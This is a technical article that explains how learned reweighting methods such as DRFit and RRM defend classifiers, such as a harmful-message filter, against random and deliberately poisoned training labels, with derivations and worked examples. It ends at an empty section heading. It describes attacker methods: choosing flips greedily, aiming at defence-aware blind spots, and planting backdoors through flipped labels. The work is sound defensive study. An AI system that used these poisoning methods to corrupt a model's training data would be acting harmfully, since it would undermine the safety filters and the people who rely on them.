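# Learned reweighting of suspect training labels as a defence against label poisoning

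## What is label poisoning, and how does it differ from ordinary labelling errors?

Label poisoning is an attack in which someone deliberately mislabels training examples, without changing their content, to damage or steer the model trained on them. Ordinary labelling errors, or random mislabelling, occur by chance. A single wrong label looks the same in both cases, but poisoned labels are distributed differently among the correct ones, and most methods for coping with wrong labels depend on how they are distributed.

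Some methods give every training example a weight and learn the weights together with the model, so that examples with suspicious labels have little influence on training. The best developed of these is DRFit, which Zetterqvist, Jörnsten and Jonasson (2021), in *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularisation*, proposed and tested for random labelling errors. Whether the approach also works when someone chooses the wrong labels deliberately is a harder question.

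### Training a filter on labelled texts

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a company wants one to screen out harmful messages. It collects 100,000 messages, of which 3,000 are harmful and the rest harmless. Its own staff label some of them and outsiders label the rest. A message's training label is the class the labeller gave it, whether or not that class is correct.

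For each text the filter computes a probability that the text is harmful, using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training consists of adjusting the parameters so that the filter's outputs fit the recorded labels. The loss on one example measures how bad the fit is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the recorded label:

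L = −ln p

If the filter gives the recorded label a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The formula does not include the true class. If a careless labeller marks a violent threat as harmless and the filter rates it 99% likely to be harmful, the loss is 4.6, as large as if the filter had made a gross mistake. Training will then adjust the parameters to move the filter's output towards the wrong label.

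A flexible model can overfit, which means it learns the peculiarities of its training examples at the expense of the general pattern and does worse on new inputs. Wrong labels make this more likely. According to Zetterqvist and colleagues, the model tries to separate examples that belong to the same class but carry different labels, and so learns a false and needlessly complicated structure. A common intuition is that a network first finds the broad boundary between classes and only later overfits by bending it around individual examples, so a wrong label tends to produce a high loss early in training.

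Weighting tries to exploit this by training the filter to minimise the sum of ω × L, where L is the loss on each example and ω is its observation weight, rather than the plain sum of losses. A text with a weight near zero has almost no influence on the filter. The weights cannot be entirely free, because training could then minimise the sum by putting all the weight on one easy example from each class. DRFit therefore adds a penalty for unequal weights, alongside a more familiar penalty for large parameters.

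### Four kinds of wrong label

How well learned reweighting can work depends on how the labels went wrong. This is easier to see if the number of errors stays fixed, say at 2,000 of the 100,000 labels, and only the process that produced them varies.

**Uniform random errors.** Every label has the same chance r of being wrong, whatever the text and whatever its class. With r at 2%, about 60 harmful texts carry the label "harmless" and 1,940 harmless texts carry the label "harmful". The second number is awkward, since it means that about 40% of the texts labelled harmful are nothing of the sort. Even so, this is the easiest case. Consider a filter that is truly wrong on a share e of texts. It disagrees with the recorded labels when it is right and the label is wrong, or the other way round, which happens at a rate of

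(1 − e)r + e(1 − r) = r + (1 − 2r)e.

As long as r is below one half, this rises with e, so the filter that disagrees least with the noisy labels is, on average, also the best one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) builds the classical positive results on this property. The defender may assume that noise makes good and bad filters harder to tell apart but does not reverse their ranking, so more data is a remedy.

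**Error rates can differ between classes.** Labellers may be more likely to miss harm than to see it where there is none. If they miss 30% of the harmful texts and wrongly flag just over 1% of the harmless ones, they again make 2,000 errors, 900 on harmful texts and 1,100 on harmless ones. These two error rates fully describe the process. The usual condition is that they add up to less than one, so one of them may exceed a half. (If they added up to exactly one, harmful and harmless texts would be equally likely to be labelled "harmful", and the labels would carry no information.) The defender can still assume that the mislabelled texts in each class are a random sample of that class. Zetterqvist and colleagues designed DRFit for this setting.

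Labelling errors can depend on the example, because people more often mislabel texts that are hard to judge. In the running example, most of the 2,000 errors would fall on sarcasm, slang and veiled threats, and few on plain cases. The literature has two standard assumptions that limit such errors. Under Massart noise, the chance of a wrong label varies from example to example but stays below a fixed limit under one half. Under Tsybakov noise, it may come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that few examples are that ambiguous. Under either assumption, the defender may assume that the right label is the more likely one for any given text. But a high loss is harder to interpret, because it may come from a correct label on a difficult text.

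The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that most algorithms up to that point dealt only with errors that don't depend on an example's features, because errors that do are complex to model. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) degraded images step by step, for instance by lowering the contrast until a dog resembled a black cat, and used a pool of classifiers to label them. Two popular methods for noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these datasets in ways that did not appear when fallible annotators produced a comparable amount of noise, so the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

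In label poisoning, an attacker looks at the data and selects which labels to change, so no probability describes the process. Diochnos shows that this selection, more than malice, is what makes poisoning different from ordinary errors. In a model called malicious classification noise, labels are exposed to the adversary at random, and the adversary decides whether to falsify each exposed label. For a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors from a finite set containing the true one, this is no harder than uniform random noise at the same rate, because wherever the adversary leaves a label correct, the true classifier's lead over a bad one either stays the same or grows.

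Wrong labels can do more harm when an adversary chooses where to put them. Diochnos gives an example with a learner that must treat all inputs within a group alike, and so assigns each group its majority label. To make the learner wrong on a whole group, the attacker needs to flip only slightly more than half of the group's labels. Changing a little over ε/2 of all labels can therefore force an error rate of at least ε. Suppose that 400 of the 3,000 harmful texts advertise the same fraudulent investment in nearly the same words. An attacker who relabels 201 of them as harmless has changed about 0.2% of the dataset, and a learner that treats the 400 texts as one group would classify them all as harmless. If 0.2% of labels were wrong at random, the expected number of wrong labels among those 400 texts would be less than one. A neural network does not sort its inputs into such distinct groups,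 so the example illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the error rate an attack would cause in practice.

A defender facing an adversary can assume only that the texts are unchanged and that the number of changed labels is limited. The attacker decides which labels to change, and whether correct labels still outnumber wrong ones in any particular neighbourhood.

### What the attacker wants, can do and knows

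The US standards agency's taxonomy (NIST, 2025) separates attacks that degrade a model's overall performance from attacks that make it fail on chosen inputs. To lower overall accuracy, an attacker who only flips labels may have to corrupt a large share of the data, and the defender will usually notice because standard performance figures drop.

A blind spot is harder to notice because the poisoned model is wrong on one group of inputs while its overall accuracy looks normal. If the filter misses every investment advertisement, its accuracy on similar data falls by only 0.4 percentage points. According to NIST, such an attack requires little knowledge of the model, and the number of poisoned examples it requires is proportional to the size of the group.

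The remaining aim is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a particular odd phrase. Attackers normally insert the trigger into training examples, but they can also plant a backdoor by changing labels alone. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examines an attack that does this by changing 3% of the labels.

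The flip budget, η, is the share of all training labels that the attacker can change. In the running example, a budget of 1% is 1,000 labels, enough to relabel a third of the 3,000 harmful texts. A budget of 3% would be enough to relabel all of them.

The harm done by flipping a given number of labels depends on which labels the attacker chooses. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) define the ideal attack as the set of flips that does the most harm on separate validation data. Finding that set exactly would mean searching through all possible combinations, so they flipped labels one at a time, each time choosing the one that did the most damage. With 20% of the labels flipped, the average error of an undefended linear classifier rose by factors of 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 on three standard datasets, one of them a spam collection.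 These classifiers learned from only 100 examples each, and 20% is a large share for an attacker to flip. A much smaller share can be enough when the attacker also writes the messages. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes spam filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, but an attacker limited to label poisoning can change only the labels.

Finally, attackers differ in what they know. Their knowledge can range from only the system's public behaviour to the training data, the model's design and the details of any defence. A defence-aware attacker knows the defence and chooses the wrong labels with it in mind. Paudice and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the learning algorithm and the data. They concede that this is unrealistic, but defend it as the way to find out how much damage an attack could do in the worst case.

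For a published method like DRFit, it is also sensible to assume that the attacker has read the paper. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) point out in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* that relying on secrecy is generally considered poor security practice, and that an attacker without access to the model could train a substitute on the available data and use it to choose which labels to flip. The exact strengths of DRFit's two penalties might stay private, but that gives little protection if an attacker can try out several values themselves.

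### How outsiders come to control labels

The most obvious way to poison labels is through crowd work, where a company pays many strangers small sums to label data. Collecting several labels per example and taking a vote would expose some malicious labellers, but it multiplies the cost, so many datasets have only one label per example. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) describes two forms of attack. A single malicious labeller can submit a very large number of labels, or several can join the workforce and each submit an ordinary number. Honest errors make the malicious labels harder to notice. In the paper's simulation, the good-faith labellers, which were small-sample neural networks, mislabelled about 7.6% of handwritten digits. If an attacker flipped 1% of the labels, those flips would be a small part of the total errors.

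Attackers can also poison labels through user reports, and they have done so against a working system. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview drawing on anti-abuse work at Google, Bursztein (2018) reports that advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter. There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommends, among other countermeasures, limiting how many training examples any one user can contribute, which in effect caps the flip budget. Attackers can respond by buying more accounts on the black market.

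Labels can also come from another model, as when a company has a larger "teacher" model label its texts and trains a small, cheap filter on the answers. As Dey and Islam note, whoever supplies the teacher then controls the labels but not the texts, which is the position of a label poisoner. The flip budget could be large, since one source may have labelled everything. Even without an attacker, the teacher can be systematically wrong about some kinds of text, mislabelling more than half of them.

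### Learning the weights from the labels under suspicion

A reweighting method does not know which labels are wrong, so it has to infer this from the losses of a model that is itself learning from the suspect labels. Zetterqvist and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" when they discuss methods that select doubtful examples for manual correction, but their own weights also depend on such losses. Dey and Islam raise a similar objection to the usual backdoor defences, which look for planted examples using a model already trained on the suspect labels.

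When errors are random, this circularity often causes no problem, because correct labels dominate almost everywhere and the model learns mainly from them. But if the attacker relabels 300 of the 400 investment advertisements as harmless, a model that has learned the proportions in this group gives "harmless" a probability of 0.75. The loss is then 0.29 on each of the 300 false labels and 1.39 on each of the 100 correct ones. A rule that lowers the weight of high-loss examples would therefore lower the weight of the correctly labelled ones.

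Suppose an attacker can change up to a fraction η of the labels and knows the loss, both penalties and their strengths. When training ends, are the weights near zero on the changed labels and well above zero on the correct ones? And does the filter perform about as well as one trained only on correct labels, including on the texts the attacker wanted it to miss?

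## How does a reweighting penalty decide which labels to distrust?

DRFit computes each observation weight from a formula. The only information it uses about an example is how badly the model fits the recorded label, relative to other examples with the same label. The formula follows from the method's penalty on unequal weights by a few lines of calculus.

### The DRFit objective

Write ℓ_i for the loss on example i, ω_i for its weight and θ for the model's parameters. Zetterqvist and colleagues look for the parameters and weights that together minimise

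Σ_i [ω_i ℓ_i + α(ω_i ln ω_i − ω_i)] + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. There is also a constraint for each class k. If n_k examples carry the label k, their weights must add up to ρ_k n_k, where ρ_k is a number that the defender sets, by default 1.

The part multiplied by α is the reweighting penalty. Zetterqvist (2021), in *Regularised Weights in Statistical Models*, writes it with an extra 1, as α(ω ln ω − ω + 1), which shifts the total by a constant and does not affect the solution. In this form, the penalty is 0 for a weight of 1, 0.15α for a weight of 0.5, 0.39α for a weight of 2, and α for a weight of 0, which removes the example.

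DRFit's weights can come very close to zero but never reach it, so training never completely removes an example, even when its loss exceeds α. The slope of the penalty is α ln ω, which becomes infinitely steep as the weight ω approaches zero. Restoring a tiny amount of weight to an ignored example therefore always lowers the penalty by more than it raises the loss.

### Solving for the weights

Suppose the parameters are fixed for the moment, so that the losses are just numbers and the complexity penalty is a constant. Each class is then a separate problem. To handle the constraint, add a Lagrange multiplier r_k, which acts as a price per unit of weight in class k. Setting the derivative with respect to ω_i to zero gives

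ℓ_i + α ln ω_i + r_k = 0

and therefore

ω_i = e^(−r_k/α) × e^(−ℓ_i/α).

The factor e^(−r_k/α) is the same for every example in the class, and the constraint determines its value:

ω_i = ρ_k n_k × e^(−ℓ_i/α) / Σ_j e^(−ℓ_j/α)

where the sum runs over all examples with the same recorded label. The objective is convex in the weights, so this is the only minimum.

The weights can now be eliminated. Multiplying the derivative condition by ω_i shows that ω_i ℓ_i + α ω_i ln ω_i equals −r_k ω_i, and these terms add up to −r_k ρ_k n_k over the class. Substituting the value of r_k and dropping constants leaves

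−α Σ_k ρ_k n_k ln(Σ_i e^(−ℓ_i/α)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where the inner sum again runs over one class. This reduced objective contains no weights, so the 100,000 weights in the running example have added no free parameters. They still do their work, because the gradient of the reduced objective is the sum of the ordinary gradients, each multiplied by its ω_i, plus the gradient of the complexity penalty.

With cross-entropy, the loss ℓ is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label, so e^(−ℓ/α) equals p^(1/α). Within a class, an example's weight is proportional to this value. At α = 1, a label with a probability of 0.9 gets nine times the weight of one with a probability of 0.1. At α = 0.5 the ratio is 81, and at α = 3 it is about 2.

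Within a class, examples with higher loss get lower weight. Changing α changes how much lower, but for a given model it cannot change the order. If a wrong label has a lower loss than a correct label in the same class, no value of α will give the wrong label the smaller weight.

### Five examples from one class

Suppose a class has five examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0, and ρ is 1, so that the weights add up to five. The model assigns the five labels probabilities of about 0.90, 0.90, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.05, which makes the fifth label the obvious suspect.

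At α = 1 the exponentials are 0.905 (twice), 0.819 (twice) and 0.050, and they sum to 3.497. Dividing each by this sum and multiplying by five gives weights of 1.29, 1.17 and 0.07. The table repeats the calculation for other values of α, and its last column gives the fifth example's share of the total pull on the model. In a two-class classifier, an example's pull on the model's score (the number that a logistic function turns into a probability) is its weight times 1 − p.

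| α | Weight at loss 0.1 | Weight at loss 0.2 | Weight at loss 3.0 | Fifth example's share of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 56% |
| 3 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.44 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 0.07 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.0001 | about 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 0.67 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Without reweighting, the one bad label among the five examples accounts for most of the influence. At α = 3, the mislabelled example has a weight of only 0.44 but still has the largest influence in the class. At α = 0.1, the two examples with a loss of 0.2 lose a third of their weight, although nothing suggests that their labels are wrong.

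Each time an example's loss rises by α, its weight is divided by e, or about 2.7. If α is much larger than the gap between the losses on correct and wrong labels, the method is close to ordinary training. If α is smaller than the normal spread of losses among correctly labelled examples, the method favours the easy ones.

In ordinary training, an example's pull is greatest when p, the probability the model gives the recorded label, is close to zero. Under DRFit, the pull is proportional to p^(1/α) × (1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1 and peaks at p = 1/(1 + α). The most influential examples are therefore those whose labels the model gives a probability of 50% when α = 1, and 91% when α = 0.1. A small α thus tends to reinforce whatever the model has already learned, right or wrong.

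### What λ and ρ do

The complexity penalty discourages the network from memorising wrong labels, which would lower their losses and so raise their weights. Suppose the network is flexible enough to memorise the fifth label, and the label's loss falls from 3.0 to 0.1. At α = 1 its weight then rises from 0.07 to 1.04, and the wrong label counts in full again. A larger λ penalises such memorisation more heavily, so wrong labels keep their high losses. If λ is too large, the model cannot fit unusual but correct examples either, and they lose weight along with the mislabelled ones. α and λ therefore have to be tuned together. Zetterqvist and colleagues note that the complexity penalty can be omitted if the model isn't overparametrised, i.e. not too flexible for the amount of data.

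Wrong labels change the apparent size of a class, and the constants ρ_k correct for this. With uniform random errors of 2%, the running example has 4,880 texts labelled harmful, of which only 2,940 are labelled correctly. If ρ is 1 and the wrong labels lose nearly all their weight, each correct one gets a weight of about 1.66. The class then counts as 4,880 harmful texts, although the dataset contains only 3,000. Setting ρ for this class to 3,000/4,880, or about 0.61, would lower that weight to about 1.02. To do this, the defender must know the true class proportions. Zetterqvist and colleagues suggest estimating them from a clean validation set or, if there isn't one, leaving every ρ_k at 1.

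Because the constraint applies to each class separately, the method cannot discard an entire rare class. If the filter fits harmful texts badly in general, they keep their total weight, and only their shares of it change. Each text's weight also depends on the losses of the other texts with its label. At α = 1, a text with a loss of 0.7 has a weight of about 0.55 if those other losses are near 0.1, and about 2.2 if they are near 1.5. A defender who uses a single cut-off to find suspicious labels in every class is therefore comparing weights on different scales.

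### Alternating between parameters and weights

Networks normally train on small random batches of examples, which works because the ordinary loss is a plain sum that a batch can estimate without bias. In the reduced objective, the sum over a class is inside a logarithm, so a batch no longer gives an unbiased estimate. For instance, if a batch contained only one example from class k and the weights were computed from that batch alone, the example would receive the full ρ_k whatever its loss.

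DRFit's algorithm therefore returns to the original objective and alternates between two steps. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the weighted loss with the weights fixed, then recomputes the weights from the formula with the parameters fixed.

The network first trains normally for a burn-in period. Its initial losses depend more on its random starting parameters than on the labels, so weights based on them would be close to arbitrary. The burn-in must last long enough for the network to learn the broad boundary between the classes, but must end before the network memorises the wrong labels.

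One of DRFit's selling points is that it is meant to avoid the need for early stopping, a common remedy for wrong labels that ends training before overfitting sets in. Zetterqvist and colleagues find early stopping unsatisfying because it amounts to defining a loss and then not minimising it. Their intuition is that DRFit's weights settle early on the large-scale structure of the data, after which training can safely run to the end. Experiments with random errors support this. However, the burn-in period also requires a decision about timing, so DRFit reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

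An example that loses weight early can recover in DRFit, because the method recomputes the weights from current losses. *Exponentiated Gradient Reweighting for Robust Training Under Label Noise and Beyond*, a 2021 paper, describes a close relative of DRFit that multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks as the loss grows, so the effects of past losses accumulate. Hard but correct examples, which often have large losses at first and small ones later, therefore cannot regain their weight. To address this, the paper adds an entropy term that moves the weights towards equality at each update. Recovery is still difficult in DRFit, because a badly fitted example has almost no influence on training, and its loss will fall only if the model learns something relevant from other examples.

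### Dropping examples entirely

The Rockafellian Relaxation Method, RRM, replaces the entropy penalty with a charge for total variation, which here is the amount of weight that moves from some examples to others. Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, give each of N examples a probability of 1/N and let training shift probability between them at a price of γ per unit. With ω_i as N times the probability of example i, the method minimises

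(1/N) Σ_i ω_i ℓ_i + (γ/2N) Σ_i |ω_i − 1|

over the parameters and the weights, which must be non-negative and add up to N.

If we hold the parameters fixed and move a small amount of probability, ε, from example i to the example with the smallest loss, the weighted loss falls by ε(ℓ_i − ℓ_min) and the penalty rises by εγ. The move therefore lowers the objective if ℓ_i exceeds ℓ_min by more than γ. Both amounts are proportional to ε, so if moving a little probability lowers the objective, moving all of example i's probability lowers it further.

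This is the core of a theorem that Chen and colleagues prove. Every example whose loss exceeds the smallest loss by more than γ gets a weight of exactly zero. Examples between the two limits keep a weight of 1, and the weight taken from the dropped examples goes to those with the smallest loss. (At exactly ℓ_min + γ, keeping and dropping an example cost the same.)

For the five losses above, γ = 1 puts the threshold at 1.1. The fifth example gets zero weight, the two at 0.2 keep a weight of 1, and the two at 0.1 split the fifth example's weight and rise to 1.5. At γ = 3 all weights stay at 1, because the highest loss is only 2.9 above the lowest. At γ = 0.05 both examples at 0.2 also get zero weight. DRFit's weights don't jump in this way as α changes, and even a large α takes a little weight from the example with the highest loss.

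In a large dataset, a single text may have the smallest loss and so receive all the released weight. If RRM drops 2,000 texts, that one gets a weight of 2,001. This usually does little harm, because a text with a loss of 0.000001 has a pull of only about 0.002 even at that weight. Chen and colleagues' algorithm can also move the weights only part of the way towards the solution in each round.

RRM's threshold, γ, is easier to interpret than α. If the defender expects 2% of labels to be wrong, the algorithm can set γ to the gap between the smallest loss and the 98th percentile of the losses, and recompute it in each round. With 100,000 texts, this drops roughly the 2,000 with the highest losses. It drops about that many even if every label is correct, so the 2% estimate needs to come from outside the method.

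Another difference is that RRM shares one total weight across the whole dataset. If the filter fits the harmful texts worse than the harmless ones, most of the dropped examples may be harmful, and nothing in the objective returns their weight to the harmful class. Chen and colleagues report that class imbalance did not affect their results on a dataset of toxic comments. This is reassuring, but it covers only one dataset, whereas DRFit's constraint holds by construction.

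### The optimistic assumption

Both methods choose the weights that make the model look best, whereas "robust" methods in much of optimisation usually prepare for the worst plausible data and therefore give more weight to high losses. Royset, Chen and Eckstrand (2023), whose *Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations* supplies the framework for RRM, argue that preparing for the worst can be a mistake when the data are already corrupted. Errors may have made a good solution look worse than it is, and a worst-case method makes it look worse still.

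If the ideal filter gives a wrong label a probability of zero, its cross-entropy loss on that label is infinite, so any fixed positive weight, however small, rules out the ideal filter. Royset and colleagues use this example to show why it matters whether a weight is exactly zero. DRFit avoids the problem differently, by shrinking the weights as the losses grow. The weighted loss is proportional to ℓ × e^(−ℓ/α), which tends to zero as ℓ goes to infinity.

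The drawback of optimism is that the objective rewards ignoring any example the model fits badly, whether the label is wrong or the model just hasn't learned that kind of text.

### Relatives of the formula

DRFit's reduced objective is a version of tilted empirical risk, which Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, define for N examples as

(1/t) ln((1/N) Σ_i e^(tℓ_i)).

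When the tilt t is −1/α and the average is taken within one class, the tilted risk is the same function of the losses as in DRFit, apart from a constant. DRFit multiplies each class's tilted risk by ρ_k n_k, sums the results and includes the complexity penalty. Some of what Li and colleagues prove therefore carries over directly. As t goes to zero (α to infinity), the tilted risk approaches the average loss in the class, and as t goes to minus infinity (α to zero), it approaches the smallest loss in the class.

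Tilted risk also allows a positive t, which raises the weight of badly fitted examples. Li and colleagues use it to improve results for neglected groups and rare classes. A defender who wants a filter to learn unusual kinds of harm and ignore wrong labels therefore has reason to use a positive t for the first goal and a negative t for the second. Li and colleagues try to do both by extending the method to several levels, with one tilt for individual examples and another for groups.

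Reweighting can make a classifier miss rare cases even when all the labels are correct. In *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025) trained a simple linear classifier on a stream of artificial points, about 10% of which belonged to a rare class. With a tilt of −0.2, the classifier raised fewer false alarms but missed about half of the rare points. Their method has no class constraint, so the rare class could lose weight as a whole.

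The weighting used by Yıldırım and colleagues also has no normalising sum. They trained on one point at a time, which reduces ordinary tilted risk to the plain loss, so they removed the logarithm and weighted each point by e^(tℓ). DRFit would have the same weights, with t = −1/α, if it kept the entropy penalty but dropped the constraint on each class total. The loss on each example would then be α(1 − p^(1/α)), up to a constant. This is generalised cross-entropy, which Chen and colleagues list among existing loss functions that tolerate wrong labels. In this sense a reweighting penalty and a robust loss function are equivalent, and DRFit mainly adds control over class totals.

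Statisticians have derived similar weights in a different way. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (Hung, Jou and Huang, 2016) proposes γ-logistic regression, whose γ is unrelated to RRM's. It also describes an earlier method by Ghosh and Basu, which weights each example by its label's probability, raised to a power, as DRFit does within a class. Both statistical methods include a correction that DRFit lacks.

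The correction matters when the right answer is genuinely uncertain. Imagine a small group of indistinguishable texts, 80% of them harmless and 20% harmful, all correctly labelled. Ordinary training gives "harmless" a probability of 0.8. Under DRFit the minority labels have higher losses and so lose weight, which raises the estimate, which lowers their weight further. If the model fits the rest of the data well and both ρ's are 1, the pulls balance when

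0.8 × p^(1/α) × (1 − p) = 0.2 × (1 − p)^(1/α) × p.

At α = 3 the solution is p = 0.89. At α = 1 there is no solution with p below 1, and only the complexity penalty keeps p from reaching 1.

γ-logistic regression avoids this by raising the model's odds to the power 1 + γ and converting them back into a sharpened probability. It raises the sharpened probability of the recorded label to the power γ/(1 + γ) to get the weight, and uses the sharpened probability again to measure the error. In the example the two changes cancel and the estimate is exactly 0.8. DRFit's exaggeration is less of a fault when labels are wrong at random, since such errors make a fitted model too hesitant. But a company that flags any text with more than a 15% chance of being harmful would see these texts pass at α = 3, although a fifth of them are harmful.

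Hung and colleagues also offer a way to decide how low a weight must be to count as suspicious. They simulate new labels from the fitted model many times and record the weights each example gets when every label comes from the model. If an example's actual weight is lower than nearly all its simulated ones, its label is worth checking. A text that is hard to classify will often get low weights in the simulations too, so its actual weight must be lower than an easy text's to count as suspicious. DRFit doesn't include this comparison for its raw weights, though a defender could in principle add it.

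Another related method gives each example a correction instead of a weight. Lee, MacEachern and Jung (2012), in *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency*, add a separate adjustable number to the model's score for each example and penalize its absolute size. In linear regression this gives Huber's loss, a standard tool of robust statistics that grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones.

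In logistic regression, this penalty caps each example's pull. With the penalty set to 0.2, an example exerts its normal pull of 1 − p up to a maximum of 0.2. In the class of five, the first four examples are below the cap and keep their full influence. The fifth example's pull drops from 0.95 to 0.2, as if it had a weight of 0.21. If its loss rose to 10, its pull would stay at 0.2, whereas under DRFit at α = 1 the pull would almost disappear.

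Even with the cap, many wrong labels can together exert a strong pull. If the filter gives each of 300 false labels a probability of 0.01, their combined pull is 297 in ordinary training, 60 with the cap and about 3 under DRFit at α = 1, assuming that it fits the rest of the class well. However, the capped loss remains convex for a linear model. Lee and colleagues also alternate between two sets of unknowns, and they show that this reaches the best overall solution if the objective is strictly convex in both sets together. DRFit's objective generally is not, even for logistic regression, because it multiplies each weight by a loss that depends on the parameters. Its alternation can therefore settle on different sets of distrusted labels depending on what the model had learned when the reweighting began.

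## How well does reweighting work when the wrong labels are random?

Zetterqvist and colleagues support DRFit with a theorem and with experiments on images. The theorem is about logistic regression, a simple model, with unlimited data, where wrong labels distort the model's confidence. In the experiments, flexible networks train on limited data and memorise wrong labels.

### What random flips do to logistic regression

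The analysis starts with two classes and a single feature x. The model gives class 1 a probability of

P(class 1) = e^(sx) / (e^(sx) + e^(−sx))

and its only parameter is the slope s. It has no intercept, so for any positive slope the boundary between the classes is at x = 0, and s only determines how fast the model grows confident as x moves away from zero. The amount of data grows without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed. Such a model can't memorise individual labels, so Zetterqvist and colleagues leave out the complexity penalty.

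If we write the recorded label y as 1 or −1, the slope that plain logistic regression finds satisfies

E[x tanh(sx)] = E[yx]

where E is the average over the data. The left side doesn't involve the labels and rises with s. Flipping each label with probability q multiplies the right side by 1 − 2q, so the slope has to fall. Plain logistic regression therefore underestimates it.

DRFit pushes the slope up again. If b = 1/α, then b = 0 means equal weights and a larger b means stronger reweighting. The slope goes to infinity as b rises towards 1, because at b = 1 DRFit in effect maximises the average probability that the model gives to the recorded labels in a class. If two examples at x and −x both carry the label 1, the probabilities the model gives to that label always add up to 1, so a steeper slope doesn't change their average. If more examples with this label lie at x than at −x, as they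 do when most labels are right, a steeper slope always raises the average. The model's predicted probabilities then go to 0 or 1 for every example, including the mislabelled ones.

So the slope is too low at b = 0 and arbitrarily high near b = 1. If it changes continuously, some value b* in between must give the slope that clean labels would give. Zetterqvist and colleagues prove this for the case where the two classes are equally common and mirror images of each other, each class is denser on its own side of zero, and both have the same flip rate, which is below a half. (In their Proposition 4, b* is printed as greater than 1, but it is below 1 in the proof and in the theorem that follows.) Without the symmetry, the slope can jump. In their constructed example with 20% wrong labels, it jumps when α is about 1.62, and no value of α gives the slopes in the gap.

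### Better confidence, same boundary

With several features, this argument ought to fail. Changing the single number b moves the estimate along a curve, and a curve in many dimensions will normally miss its target. The main theorem covers a case in which it doesn't. Suppose that the features in each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Σ, that the class means are μ and −μ, and that the classes are equally common. If every label flips with the same probability, below one half, DRFit's estimate is

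ŝ(b) = c(b) Σ⁻¹μ

where c(b) is a positive number that rises with b and goes to infinity as b approaches 1. Clean labels would give Σ⁻¹μ itself. DRFit therefore recovers the clean estimate exactly at the b for which c(b) = 1.

But the model assigns an example to class 1 whenever s·x is positive, and multiplying s by a positive number never changes that sign. Every b from 0 up to 1 therefore gives the same decision boundary, including b = 0, which is plain logistic regression. Zetterqvist and colleagues write that DRFit performs strictly better in this setting. Its parameters and probabilities are better, but the plain model already classifies every example as the clean model would, so reweighting corrects the model's confidence without changing its classifications.

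Suppose x has a standard deviation of 1 in both classes and a mean of 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0. The clean slope is 1. If 20% of the labels flip at random, the plain model's slope is about 0.36, and DRFit recovers the clean slope at b ≈ 0.57, or α ≈ 1.8. At x = 1, the clean model gives class 1 a probability of 0.88, while the plain model trained on noisy labels gives it 0.67. Both models and DRFit classify 84% of examples correctly.

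Confidence can still matter a great deal. A company that flags anything with more than a 15% chance of belonging to class 1 would wrongly flag 45% of class 0 with the clean slope and 92% with the plain one. Raising the threshold to 35% would fix this without reweighting, because the ranking of the examples hasn't changed. Both reweighting and raising the threshold require information that the noisy labels don't directly supply. The theorem guarantees that a suitable b exists, but its value depends on the flip rate and is zero when the labels are clean.

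Reweighting seems to work well even without the Gaussian assumption. In two numerical checks with a pair of independent, uniformly distributed features, Zetterqvist and colleagues found that the best b reduced the estimate's distance from the clean estimate to 6.4% and 4.6% of its original value. They have no general bound on the remaining distance. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds without assuming Gaussian features for tilted risk, which has the same form as DRFit's objective within one class. With a negative tilt, the gap between the tilted risk on n training examples and the true average loss shrinks at a rate of up to 1/√n, depending on how heavy the tail of the losses is. The paper also gives guarantees for training data that contain outliers. These results limit how misleading the objective can be, but they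 don't show that minimizing it recovers the clean parameters.

### Where the proof relies on random flips

The theorem requires random label flips because they keep the boundary from tilting. If a combination of features is statistically independent of the model's score, random flips are independent of it too. The combination then carries no information about the recorded label, and using it would not improve the model's predictions. If labellers instead make most of their mistakes on examples where the combination is high, it helps to predict the recorded label, and the fitted direction can tilt towards it. Changing b then moves the estimate along a path that need not pass through the clean estimate.

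Diochnos lists a noise model called constant-partition noise, in which the error rate differs between fixed regions of the input space but errors are random within each region. Even without an adversary, the proof no longer applies if those regions differ in a feature that the clean model ignores.

The result about the slope needs a weaker assumption, only that the errors lower E[yx], but even that can fail. A lazy labeller who judges every example by the sign of x makes mistakes only on examples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary, so the recorded classes look perfectly separated. Plain logistic regression then has an infinite slope and is overconfident, so raising b would be the wrong response.

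The theorem also needs the same flip rate in both classes. For unequal rates, the evidence comes from experiments.

### DRFit on images

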